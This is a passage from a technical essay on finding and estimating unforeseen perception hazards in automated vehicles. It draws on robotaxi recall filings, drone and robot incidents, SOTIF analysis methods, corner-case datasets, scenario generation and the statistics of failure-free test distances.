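- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a "low damage score".
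- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer away.

Waymo does not define the damage score, but presumably it estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do. A car needs such an estimate because braking hard for every plastic bag is also dangerous. The pole is therefore a real case of an obstacle being assigned a wrong property. The map was also wrong, since Waymo's own specification required it to include a hard edge. Waymo corrected both errors, and either correction alone might have prevented the collision.

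The four conditions in Waymo's list are more likely to occur together than they would be if they were independent, because an alley makes several of them likely at once. Poles there often stand inside the road boundary, mapped edges may be missing and there is little else to steer around. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that each condition holds in 1 per cent of pullovers. If the conditions were independent, there would be one collision in 100 million pullovers. Now suppose that 1 per cent of pullovers happen in alleys, that three of the conditions each hold in half of those, and that the low damage score still occurs one time in a hundred. The result is 0.01 × 0.5³ × 0.01, or one collision in 80,000 pullovers, which is 1,250 times as often. A reviewer who sees a list like this should ask which kinds of place meet most of its conditions.

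The last condition could also have hidden the weakness during testing. If a parked car or a bin stood beside a pole, the Waymo car would have avoided both, and the log would have shown a correct manoeuvre.

### Missed, lost or unclear

On 8 May 2025 in San Francisco, an e-scooter rider ran into a stopped, empty Zoox robotaxi and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a Zoox car that is stopped, or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second, might set off while no longer detecting a person lying in certain positions close to it.

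The word "continuing" suggests that the software was tracking the person and then lost them, which is a different fault from never detecting someone on the ground. Better recognition of people lying down might fix a failed first detection. But if the person has dropped into a blind area close to the car, the software needs to keep a record that someone was there. Zoox describes the remedy only as a software update, so an outsider can't tell which of these changes it made.

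Zoox says the risk does not arise at higher speeds, partly because a separate system detects impacts and alerts remote staff. This incident began with an impact, but Zoox does not say in the filing whether that system reacted.

A second Zoox recall involved smoke. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox car drove into a fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and not yet closed off with cones. It braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with guidance from a remote operator. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes the defect as a possible failure to "detect and respond to heavy smoke". That wording covers both a missed detection and a late response. The late braking fits either, since the car may have reacted to the smoke too late or reacted only to what was behind it.

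Zoox had already thought of smoke, since it wrote in the filing that the update "enhances existing capability" to handle it. This suggests the smoke was not an unknown unknown, even though Zoox calls this "the only event of this kind" in its experience. How rare the event was depends on what counts as the same kind. Zoox cars may have encountered heavy smoke at a fire with no cones only once, but dense fog, steam or dust many times.

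Waymo's collisions with chains and gates are even harder to diagnose. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16, seven from December 2022 to April 2024 that NHTSA had raised and nine more from February to December 2024 that Waymo reported. Waymo attributes them to how the software detected the barrier or how it responded to the detection, but doesn't say how many belong to each. A missed detection is plausible for a chain, which is thin and reflects few laser pulses, but less so for a gate. NHTSA described several of the incidents it was investigating as collisions with "clearly visible objects" that a competent driver would be expected to avoid (The Star, *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*, 2025).

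Waymo states that it had already identified chains and gates as an area for improvement, and was updating its software, when NHTSA opened its investigation in May 2024. So for at least part of the period, the company knew about the hazard but had not yet fixed it. The improved software had reached every car by 26 December 2024, more than two years after the earliest of the 16 collisions.

### Detected and driven into

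Planning is most clearly at fault in a 2026 Waymo recall. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water potentially too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo says the defect is that on faster roads the car may slow for such water but not stop.

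A more sensitive detector might not have helped in this incident, because the perception software had already flagged the danger and the planner chose a response suited to a large puddle. The software may also have misjudged the water's depth, since cameras and lidar mostly record the surface of muddy water. Even so, when a system has flagged that it can't determine whether a road is passable, the planner should stop the vehicle, at least where it can do so safely.

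Waymo responded the same day by narrowing the ODD. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. A permanent fix was still in development when Waymo filed the report in May. A restriction like this can take effect within hours because it requires no retraining or retesting, but it protects the cars only from floods that the company can anticipate.

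### Two cases outside road traffic

In November 2023, an industrial robot at a vegetable packaging plant in Goseong, South Korea, seized a man and crushed him against a conveyor belt. He worked for a company that installs such robots and had come to check this one. Police said the robot had apparently identified the man as a box, according to a Yonhap report carried by The Korea Times (2023). The story became a popular example of misclassification.

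The early account that the robot mistook the man for a box was probably wrong. A day later, in CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), one police official said the machine was not AI-powered and simply moved boxes onto pallets. Another, who spoke anonymously, said it was "clearly not" a case of a robot confusing a human with a box. The robot used sensors to detect boxes, and security footage indicated that the man had walked up to it holding one.

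If that account is right, the detector correctly identified a box, and the robot reached for it. The machine had no representation of people, so its output could not have depended on whether somebody was holding the box. Better classification of boxes would not have saved the man, but a fence might have, or a sensor that stops the arm when anything else enters its reach. The police were still investigating at the time, so this diagnosis is tentative.

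In the other case, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane nine minutes apart in Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025. Ground crews scanned the surroundings for obstructions twice a day, but workers put up the crane between 7:30 and 8:00, after that morning's scan at about 6:58. The drones' planned altitude was about 200 feet, and the crane operator estimated that the boom reached 197 feet.

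The first drone's flight data end at 9:49:03, about 150 feet short of the crane (Unmanned Airspace, *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*). The second drone left the delivery centre at 9:56:25 (NTSB Reports, *Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA*, 2025). Amazon's system therefore sent the second drone along the same route seven minutes after losing contact with the first. Checking why contact was lost would have prevented the second collision, even if nobody had known about the crane.

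The designers had clearly anticipated cranes, since the crews were looking for tall obstructions, but the model of the airspace was out of date for up to half a day at a time. AvBrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane* reports that Amazon is confident "there wasn't an issue with the drones or the technology that supports them". This can be true only if nobody expected the drones to detect a crane for themselves in normal flight. Neither NTSB record describes what the drones' sensors picked up, so the questions about detection and judgement are still unanswered.

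Early press accounts also misled readers about two earlier Amazon drone crashes, in December 2024. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* recounts that Bloomberg blamed rain for disturbing the sensors, but that the NTSB's final report found there had been no rain in the area that day. Engineers who rely on the first news story may look for the wrong fault.

### Familiar objects in unforeseen combinations

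None of these incidents involves an object that would have puzzled a bystander. A woman, a bicycle, a pickup, a pole, a chain, smoke, water and a crane are all ordinary things. In most of the cases, the difficulty came from how they were combined:

- a person pushing a bicycle where there is no crossing
- a pickup travelling backwards, at an angle, partly in the next lane
- a pole inside the drivable area of an alley, with nothing beside it
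- a person lying against a car that is about to move off
- a fire scene behind smoke, before anyone has put out cones
- a crane that went up half an hour after the check for cranes

Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports recalls that look similar. Incidents involving chains and gates are the main exception, because the object alone seems to have been enough to cause them.

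Few of these failures come from ontological uncertainty, strictly defined. Most come from untested combinations of known things, which fall in area 3 (unknown and hazardous) of the SOTIF scheme. A reviewer who checked only whether "pedestrian" and "pickup" were on the label list would have passed the software in both the Tempe and the towed-pickup cases. A better check is whether anyone has considered what those objects might be doing and what they might be next to.

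There are two reasons to be cautious about this conclusion. First, people describe incidents in words they already have, so almost anything looks like a combination of familiar things once somebody has explained it. A reader of the recall filing sees the towed pickup as a combination of a pickup and a truck, but for a predictor with one motion model for vehicles, it was in effect a new kind of object. Second, the sample is biased because these incidents became public through a collision, an injury or a regulator's interest. A car that drove safely past something truly strange would have left no public record.

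### One fault in every car

In all six robotaxi recalls described above, the company estimated that 100 per cent of the listed vehicles had the defect, because they ran the same software. A worn brake hose, by contrast, usually affects only some of the cars a factory has built.

| Recall | Vehicles | Entry under "description of the cause" |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, towed pickup (2024) | 444 | Not reported |
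| Waymo, utility pole (2024) | 672 | Not reported |
| Waymo, chains and gates (2025) | 1,212 | Not reported |
| Zoox, person lying beside the car (2025) | 270 | Car may not detect the person below 0.5 m/s |
| Waymo, flooded road (2026) | 3,791 | Blank |
| Zoox, heavy smoke (2026) | 105 | Blank |

The two Waymo cars that hit the same pickup shared a predictor and its fault, so the first collision was a strong sign that a second was coming. When a human driver misreads a strange tow, by contrast, the next driver may well read it correctly. According to FLYING, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association made a similar point about the drones, arguing that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes suggested "a systemic problem".

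As a fleet grows, a shared fault appears sooner and more often. The flooded-road recall covered 3,791 vehicles, about 8.5 times as many as the 444 in the towed-pickup recall. If each car drives the same distance as before, a combination of conditions that the smaller fleet would meet once in two years would occur about every three months in the larger one.

But a fleet can also be repaired all at once. Waymo began sending out a fix 9 days after the collisions with the pickup and finished 32 days after them. The company must still decide whether to keep the cars running in the meantime. Zoox paused all its driverless vehicles after the scooter incident until it had installed the new software, which took 13 days. Waymo kept its service running while it updated its cars. That was defensible because the situation was exceptionally rare and the impacts were slow, but Waymo had to judge the rarity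 from the same experience that had failed to reveal the problem.

### What recall filings leave out

Five of the six filings give no cause, and the sixth gives one that only restates the defect. A missing cause doesn't always mean the company doesn't know it. Zoox wrote that it investigated the root cause of the smoke incident for more than two weeks, but it still left the cause field blank. Waymo explained the pickup incident more fully in its blog post than in the official form. A reviewer should read everything a company has published about an incident and treat a blank field as missing evidence.

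The manufacturer writes these filings, which are three or four pages long. They contain no sensor recordings and no timeline like the one for Tempe, so an outsider has to infer which stage failed from a few carefully chosen words. "May have incorrectly predicted" and "may slow but not stop" are specific enough to support a diagnosis, but "the manner in which the object was detected or how the Waymo ADS responded" is too vague. The filings can also contain errors, such as the towed-pickup filing's date for the recall decision, 7 February 2023, which is ten months before the collisions. The year should be 2024.

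Even NTSB's much fuller account of Tempe depended on data that Uber supplied, and Uber ran the test of the new software. But in that case NTSB's investigators could ask for a playback of the sensor data and build their own timeline from it. A safety reviewer inside a company, or a regulator with the power to demand records, should likewise ask for time-stamped outputs of the detector, tracker, predictor and planner, and for the design documents from before the incident.

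The filings also give no failure rates. Waymo calls an encounter with such a tow "exceptionally rare", but doesn't give the number of times its cars had met one or the distance they had driven. Sixteen collisions with chains and gates would be a high failure rate if the cars had met 20 such barriers, but a very low one if they had met 200,000. The filings omit near misses too, which could reveal the same fault without a collision.

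Recalls cover only some of the incidents. NHTSA's investigation of Waymo ended in July 2025 with 367 reports, 109 of them involving crashes, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. The two recalls NHTSA cited when closing it, one over a utility pole and the other over chains and gates, account for 17 collisions. Many of the other crashes may have had nothing to do with perception, but the recall filings don't show how many. Companies also don't report everything that regulators consider relevant. In its notice opening the investigation, NHTSA said it learned of some incidents, such as cars driving in opposing lanes or entering construction zones, from publicly available reports.

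The manufacturer is also the source of the statement that an update has fixed the problem. Waymo said only that its new software "significantly reduced the likelihood" of hitting chains and gates, and gave no figures. In another case, NHTSA has doubts about the remedy itself. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* describes an inquiry, opened on 6 November 2026 and covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, into a recall meant to stop the cars from passing stopped school buses with their red lights flashing. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said every car had the corrected software.

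## Searching for unforeseen hazards before release

A recall reveals a weakness only after a car has hit something or come close to it. To find weaknesses earlier, engineers have to search for triggering conditions deliberately. ISO 21448 requires this search but, as Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer point out in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), does not specify how to produce the test scenarios. The usual order is:

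1. Describe the ODD.
2. List what the system could meet there.
3. Analyse how each item could bring out a weakness.
4. Test the system on the items that look dangerous.
5. Add every surprise to the list and repeat the analysis.

*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes the first four steps in roughly the same order. The fifth step matters most for unknown unknowns, because the first list contains only what someone had already thought of.

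### The steps on a test robot

*Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues, 2023) applies these steps to SPIDER, a mobile robot with automatic emergency braking. Lidars at its four corners map the occupied space around it, and the robot brakes when an object comes too close.

The ODD is deliberately simple: a one-way road with a stationary object at the end, in clear weather on dry asphalt. To build the list, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues split broad categories into finer ones, for example from environmental conditions to weather, then snow, then heavy snow. They keep the conditions that make sense for this ODD and add them one at a time, so that the cause of any failure is clear. For each condition, they consider whether it could affect the sensors, the interpretation of the sensor data, the braking decision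 or the braking itself. Three rows of their analysis sheet read roughly as follows:

| Condition | Threshold | What goes wrong | Hazard | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy snow | Visibility under 0.5 km and over 5 mm of precipitation an hour | Lidar range drops below the distance to the object | Collision | Add radar |
| Heavy fog | Visibility under 0.2 km | Lidar registers fog as objects | Needless emergency braking | Better algorithms, additional sensors |
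| Heavy rain | Over 7.6 mm an hour | Wet asphalt lengthens the braking distance | Collision | Detect rain and brake earlier |

The rain row shows why the analysis has to go beyond perception. The robot brakes when its distance to the object falls to

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*)

where *v* is its speed, *ρ* its response time, *a* the most it could accelerate during that time and *b* the braking it can rely on. At 50 km/h, with *ρ* = 1 second, *a* = 2 m/s² and *b* = 5 m/s², the distance is 40 metres. Suppose that wet asphalt reduces the actual braking to 3 m/s² (an invented figure). At a constant 50 km/h, the robot covers 14 metres before it responds and needs another 32 to stop, so it hits the object at about 21 km/h. The lidar has seen the object perfectly well throughout.

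Adding one condition at a time makes failures easy to diagnose, but it misses the combinations behind most public incidents. A list of 100 conditions has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, too many for experts to discuss one by one. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) therefore systematically combines layers of the ODD with a list of 21 driving behaviours. As future work, it proposes labelling fleet recordings in the same way. Engineers could then look up which combinations their cars have never driven.

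### From triggering condition to collision

To analyse a condition, engineers follow a chain of causes. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, set out the version in ISO 21448 and add detail to it. Take a stopped vehicle with an unusual appearance, seen in bad weather:

- The appearance and the weather together are the triggering condition.
- They activate a functional insufficiency, in this case a detector that finds too few obstacles.
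- The detector makes an error by reporting nothing.
- The car shows hazardous behaviour by failing to brake.
- Harm follows if the vehicle is in the car's lane and nobody avoids the collision in time.

Some conditions, such as the colour of the stopped vehicle, can affect only what the camera records. Others, such as the grip of the road, affect only how bad the collision is, and a team that analyses images alone will miss them.

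A single error is rarely dangerous. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second can brake at 5 m/s² and could detect a stopped vehicle from 80 metres away. The car needs 22.5 metres to stop, which leaves 57.5 metres, or 3.8 seconds, to spare. At ten frames a second, the detector can miss the vehicle in 38 consecutive frames and the car can still stop in time. If it misses ten more, the car will hit the vehicle at 12 metres per second. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore specify hazardous patterns of errors over time instead of single errors. A detector that misses one frame in ten may be safe if the misses are scattered, but not if one triggering condition causes them all in a row.

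Engineers can also work backwards from a failure to its causes. Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) applies guide words such as "no", "less" and "more" to the intended braking, which gives a short list of deviations: no braking, too little braking and too much braking. The analyst then works out which detector errors could cause each deviation, and what might cause those errors. This helps with unknown unknowns because "no braking for an obstacle ahead" covers a horse-drawn carriage even if nobody has listed carriages. The analysis doesn't identify carriages as a hazard, but it can lead to a safeguard that works for them.

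### A model with a row for the unknown

A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities for each effect. Gansch and Adee build a small one for the cars-and-pedestrians camera described earlier, in which the analysts add a third kind of true object, "unknown":

| True object | How often it occurs | Output: car | Output: pedestrian | Car or pedestrian | Output: none |
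|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Pedestrian | 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Unknown | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The "car or pedestrian" column holds the analysts' uncertainty about how the classifier performs, since the classifier never gives that output. For an unknown object, they expect a wrong label one time in five but can't say which one.

To find out where the misses come from, multiply each object's frequency by its probability of "none":

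- Cars: 0.6 × 0.045 = 0.027
- Pedestrians: 0.3 × 0.045 = 0.0135
- Unknown objects: 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07

The total is 0.1105, so the camera misses about 11 per cent of all objects. Unknown objects account for 0.07/0.1105, or about 63 per cent, of the misses, although they make up only 10 per cent of all objects.

These figures are illustrative, not measurements, and the printed "unknown" row adds to 0.9 instead of 1. The error makes little difference to the result. If the missing 0.1 belongs under "none", the share of misses rises to 66 per cent.

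How often unknown objects occur matters much more. If they made up 1 per cent of objects instead of 10, they would cause about 14 per cent of the misses. At about 6 per cent of objects, they would cause half. Nobody can measure this frequency directly, and estimating how much remains unfound is a separate problem.

The network still helps the team decide where to put effort. If more training data halved the misses on cars and pedestrians, the overall miss rate would fall only from 11 to 9 per cent, and even perfect detection of both would leave it at 7 per cent. To reduce it further, the team has to extend the model. When it discovers horse-drawn carriages, for example, the team adds a row for them, with probabilities it can measure in tests.

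### Finding triggering conditions in test data

Test results can also point to conditions that are missing from the experts' list. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, search for scenes that the current list explains badly and then have experts look for whatever is unusual about them. They tested the method on recordings from a car with four lidars, made mostly on European highways. It works as follows:

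1. Experts draw a Bayesian network of the conditions that might make the lidar system miss an object. In the test, these were weather, road condition, illumination, reflection, occlusion (something in the way) and truncation (part of the object out of view).
2. A program counts how often misses occur under each combination of conditions in 80 per cent of the data. If the system missed 10 of 1,000 objects seen under the same conditions, the probability of a miss is 0.01.
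3. For every object in the other 20 per cent, the program looks up the probability of what actually happened. It then calculates a p-value, which is roughly the share of training records whose outcome was at least as improbable.
4. The program flags a scene if more than 5 per cent of its objects have a p-value below 5 per cent.
5. Experts examine each flagged scene and either suggest a new condition or put the result down to chance.
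6. The experts add the new condition to the network and repeat the test. If the program now flags fewer scenes, the condition probably belongs there.

Suppose a miss under good conditions has a p-value of 3 per cent. A scene with 20 objects and two such misses gets a flag, because 10 per cent of its objects are improbable. In a scene with fewer than 20 objects, one such miss is enough, so chance alone will produce some flags.

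On average, the program flagged 3.68 per cent of the test scenes, few enough for people to examine. Adee and colleagues then took the runs with the most flags. In the test for missed objects, the experts suggested a new condition for 33 of 62 flagged scenes and found nothing new in the other 29. They retested the conditions for which the data already had labels:

| Change to the network | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
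|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects misses | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects reflection | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Highway or city affects misses | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Vehicle activity, such as parked or moving, affects misses | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Truncation removed | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

The result for highway versus city is inconclusive because the data contained 199,645 highway points and only 863 city points. Elsewhere the paper reports about 20,000 instances in the whole dataset, so these counts may use a different unit.

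The test shows that the method can improve an incomplete list, but traffic density is hardly an unforeseen hazard. "Cars loaded on a trailer", which the experts noted five times, is more interesting because it resembles the towed pickup that two Waymo cars hit in 2023. Adee and colleagues could not test it because nobody had labelled trailers carrying cars. The experts also noted eight labelling errors in the reference data.

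The method counts a miss only when a labelled object has no matching detection, so it cannot count objects that the labellers also overlooked. Because the program divides the data at random, a rare condition may be just as common in the training part as in the test part, and the network then treats its effects as normal. Adee and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and note that a missing third variable might explain the apparent effect of traffic density.

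*Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer, 2023) fits a separate network for each 20-by-10-metre cell around the car. The lidar system missed fewer objects near the car and slightly more in front of it and to its right. Position therefore matters for this system, as it did for the camera detectors that Mütze and colleagues tested.

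### Searching recorded drives

A corner-case dataset is a collection of rare and difficult scenes. For the one that Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *CODA*, built, an object had to be in or about to enter the vehicle's path, and had to be either outside the common classes or an unusual example of one. They filtered a million recorded scenes from Chinese cities in four steps:

1. A program removes the lidar points at ground level and groups the rest into objects, without using any labels.
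2. It discards objects that a second network identifies as background, such as buildings, poles and vegetation.
3. It discards objects that an ordinary detector recognises as a common class.
4. People check the remaining scenes, about 10 per cent of the total, and label the unusual objects.

This left 1,057 scenes, about one in a thousand. Scenes chosen by hand from two smaller datasets brought CODA to 1,500 scenes and 5,937 objects in 34 classes, including dogs, strollers and many traffic cones and barriers.

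The best detector scored 12.8 per cent on CODA, compared with 40.4 per cent on the dataset it was trained for. The score is average recall, the share of objects found, averaged over increasingly strict requirements for how closely the predicted box must fit the object. Under the loosest requirement alone, the same detector found 23 per cent of objects. The detectors date from 2022 or earlier, so these figures are weak evidence of how current ones perform.

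Li and colleagues tested the filter on 309 scenes that people had selected without it. It found only 64 per cent of the large unusual objects and 40 per cent of the medium-sized ones, even when a loosely fitting box counted as a detection.

The search misses some hazards because of its design. Step 1 removes anything lying flat on the road. Step 2 can remove a fallen tree or a utility pole standing in an alley. Step 3 removes any strange object that the detector confidently classifies as a car, which is one of the errors the search should find. A team could reduce the losses from step 3 by manually checking a random sample of the objects it discards.

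General-purpose vision-language models offer another way to search old recordings. *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection* (2026) tested ten of them on PeSOTIF, a dataset of difficult driving scenes. In the paper's examples, the models located uncommon objects that are hard for conventional detectors to detect. Engineers could run such a model on stored drives, where speed hardly matters, and examine every object it finds that the car's own detector missed.

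Much of the data from a car's sensors is never stored, though. *Behavior Forests* (2024) estimates that 60 million German vehicles driving an hour a day would produce 8.64 zettabytes a year, and cites a finding that selection in the vehicle can discard 99.98 per cent of data. The remaining 0.02 per cent would still be 1.7 billion gigabytes a year. The rule for selecting data therefore limits which surprises engineers can find later.

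Tesla uses a rule called shadow mode, in which the software predicts a path while a human drives, and the car records data when the two disagree. If a driver swerves around a ladder that the software hasn't detected, the car records the event, even though nobody wrote a rule about ladders. But if the ladder lies just outside the lane, the driver goes straight, as the software predicted, and the car records nothing. *Behavior Forests* calls shadow mode an error detector rather than a complete approach to recording.

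Safety drivers in test cars can fill part of this gap. According to *Mutual Benefit* (2024), companies usually ask them to log perception errors even when they don't have to intervene, such as when the car detects an object that isn't there. A missed object beside the road is harder for them to notice unless a screen shows what the car has detected.

Engineers can also write rules that trigger recording when a particular event occurs, and *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (2026) proposes using language models to write them. This makes the rules easier to write, but someone still has to think of the event.

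### Generating scenarios

Simulation allows engineers to test situations that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. Birkemeyer and colleagues reviewed 159 papers on generating driving scenarios, all published before 2023, and found five techniques:

- reconstructing or varying recorded drives
- optimisation, in which a program keeps changing a scenario to make it more dangerous
- systematic combination of listed elements
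- design by experts
- random choice

Optimisation is good at causing failures but tends to stay near the first weakness it finds. Combination covers a wider range of scenarios, but many of them are harmless. Recorded drives are realistic but contain only situations the recording vehicles encountered. Birkemeyer and colleagues recommend using all three together.

An optimiser can also produce the same crash hundreds of times. *Dynasto* (2026) therefore reduces each failure to a sequence of events, such as a lane change followed by braking, and groups similar sequences. The number of groups is a much better measure of what a search has discovered than the number of crashes.

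Language models can now run the whole cycle of generating, testing and revising scenarios. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) tested a simulated robot that had learned to visit numbered tiles in order while avoiding obstacles. They used two language models on a laptop, one to write room layouts and the other to criticise them. A simulator ran each layout and returned the results, and the first model then either varied a layout that had caused trouble or wrote a new one.

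Hodge and colleagues compared 512 of these layouts with two sets of 512 random ones and ran each layout 50 times. The robot completed about 80 per cent of the runs on random layouts. On the language models' layouts, it completed fewer runs and had more collisions. The worst layout had a dense cluster of obstacles near the start. In 50 runs on that layout, the robot ran out of time 15 times, visited a wrong tile 7 times and had 89 collisions. The tests also showed that the robot doesn't recognise when it is boxed in. It either keeps trying until time runs out or pushes an obstacle aside.

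The comparison probably overstates the language models' advantage. They usually used the permitted maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, while the random layouts often had fewer, so some of the extra failures may come simply from clutter. Random layouts with the maximum of both would have been a fairer baseline. The models also covered less of the room because they tended to arrange obstacles in circles, lines and arcs. Hodge and colleagues recommend using their method to supplement random generation.

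Generators trained on video can simulate much more than a fixed library of objects. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) shows simulated camera and lidar data for a tornado, a fire and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* also describes a simulated elephant. It explains that the system can simulate things Waymo's fleet has never encountered because it builds on Genie 3, a model trained on a huge range of video.

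Engineers who have such a tool may still not use it on the right case. Waymo published its flood scene in February 2026, two months before the flooded-road incident that led to a recall, and has not said whether it had simulated floods on faster roads. Engineers also cannot check the realism of simulated lidar readings of a tornado against fleet data if the fleet has never encountered one.

### Paying people to find errors

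People can think of things that no dataset contains. *Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, describes a task that pays online workers to submit examples they expect a model to get wrong. The reward grows with the size of the error, so workers earn more for a wrong answer given with 95 per cent confidence than for one given with 55 per cent. This directs them to errors that a confidence threshold would not catch. The approach relies on people being better than machines at seeing where a dataset may have gaps, according to a summary by the NYU Center for Data Science.

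Two related methods give the search more guidance. In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law approximate a model's confident predictions with simple rules, then show workers the rules and challenge them to find counterexamples. For a driving system, a rule might be "four wheels and a windscreen in a lane means a car that will follow the lane", and a worker might reply with a car on a trailer. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) instead divides existing data into groups and uses an algorithm that samples increasingly from the groups where it finds the most errors. This is efficient, but it can't find objects missing from the data.

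All three use "unknown unknown" for a confident error, which differs from ontological uncertainty. For example, a network may confidently mislabel a bicycle, even though its designers knew about bicycles. The definition also leaves out cases where a detector draws no box around an object, which was the most common failure in the tests by Montoya and colleagues. A company that adapted the idea to driving would have to pay for missed objects as well.

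Who took part would also matter, because workers from one city are likely to overlook many of the same hazards as the engineers. Farmers, tow-truck drivers, firefighters and people from other countries will have seen different things on the road.

### Searching only what somebody described

The main objection to these methods is that a generator or taxonomy searches only the space its designers described. In their review, Birkemeyer and colleagues found that none of the automated approaches they examined covered every element a real ODD is likely to need. Missing elements included gravel, yellow lane markings, motorbikes, snow and a traffic light with a broken bulb. The layouts in the robot test had the same limit. Their format allowed only stationary tiles and obstacles, so the search could not have produced a person walking through the room.

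The reviewers identified the missing elements from their own knowledge, so these were hardly unknown unknowns. They suspect that limits of the simulators explain some of the gaps. A team can find such gaps with little effort by giving its list to outsiders and comparing it with what the simulator can represent. Even if these checks find nothing missing, they cannot prove that the list is complete.

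Defenders of taxonomies and generators can argue that most of the public incidents involved familiar things in untested combinations. A search through combinations could have produced a pickup towed backwards at an angle if its parameters included towing and orientation. This is a good argument for area 3 as a whole, but it doesn't address unlisted objects. Video-trained generators can produce a wider range of scenes, but an engineer still has to request an unusual object such as an elephant or recognise that it is relevant when it appears.

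Methods that start from observations are less limited by what people can imagine, because they can record a surprise before anybody has a name for it. The statistical test flags a scene without identifying why it is unusual, lidar grouping finds a solid object without needing a label for it, and shadow mode relies on a human driver's reaction. These methods can still miss hazards in places where the vehicles have not driven or in data that their filters discard. People can describe hazards that no vehicle has recorded, but nobody knows how many they leave out.

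A programme needs at least one source of surprises that doesn't depend on the team's own description of the operating environment. It should spend some of its effort on new places and new people instead of more runs of the same scenario generator. It should also log which method found each surprise, when, and whether another method had already found it. If shadow mode keeps finding objects that the taxonomy lacks, the taxonomy needs revising. The log also provides the counts for estimating how much remains undiscovered.

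## Estimating how much remains undiscovered

Even a thorough search will miss some triggering conditions. ISO 21448 calls for developers to argue that the remaining ones are unlikely enough to tolerate, but Burton and McDermid (2023) point out in *Closing the gaps* that the standard gives no guidance on how many can acceptably remain.

A team can still estimate how often its vehicle will fail and how often it will encounter something new. Both estimates are based on what the vehicle has already encountered, so each requires an assumption about what the vehicle hasn't encountered yet.

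### Driving without a failure

Suppose failures occur independently and at a constant average rate, one every *D* kilometres. The Poisson distribution then gives the probability of driving *d* kilometres with no failure as exp(−*d*/*D*). To find a distance that such a car would survive only 5 per cent of the time, set this to 0.05:

exp(−*d*/*D*) = 0.05, so *d* = *D* × ln 20 ≈ 3*D*

A team that wants 95 per cent confidence in a mean distance of at least *D* between failures needs to drive about 3*D* without one, which statisticians call the rule of three. In an example by Burton and colleagues, the target is 3.85 million km between collisions, which requires about 11.5 million km without a collision. They give 11.6 million, which matches 3 × 3.85 = 11.55 after rounding.

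The result means that a car no better than the target would have had at least one collision in 95 out of 100 such tests, not that this car has a 95 per cent probability of meeting the target.

A report by RAND, a US research organisation, treats the failure-free distance as a lower bound, since real vehicles will have some failures. One collision during the test raises the requirement from 3*D* to 4.74*D*, or 18.3 million km in the example, and two raise it to 6.3*D*. Higher confidence also requires more distance. At 99 per cent, the factor for a failure-free test is ln 100, or 4.6. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) quotes a calculation that, at 99 per cent confidence, a car must drive 725,000 miles without a crash, or 300 million without a fatal crash, to show that it does better than human drivers.

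For fatal accidents, the required test distances are impractically long. From German traffic figures for 2019, *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) estimates that one car would drive continuously for an average of 285 to 5,700 years before a fatal accident. Tripling that gives 855 to 17,100 years, so a thousand cars driving day and night would need between ten months and 17 years. Perception can account for only part of the permitted risk, because other parts of the vehicle also cause accidents. If its share is a tenth, the test has to be ten times as long, unless redundant sensor channels reduce the amount of data needed.

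This method has the advantage of needing no list of hazards, because an object that nobody has thought of still counts towards the failure rate as often as it turns up on the test routes. But a test reveals little about events that happen much less than once in the distance driven. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, imagine a campaign with 100 million miles of recorded road data and 10 million miles of road tests. An event that happens on average once in 100 million miles has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from the recordings and a 90 per cent chance of being absent from the road tests. One event this rare hardly matters, but if there were a thousand different kinds, one of them would occur every 100,000 miles on average.

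### Changes that undermine the count

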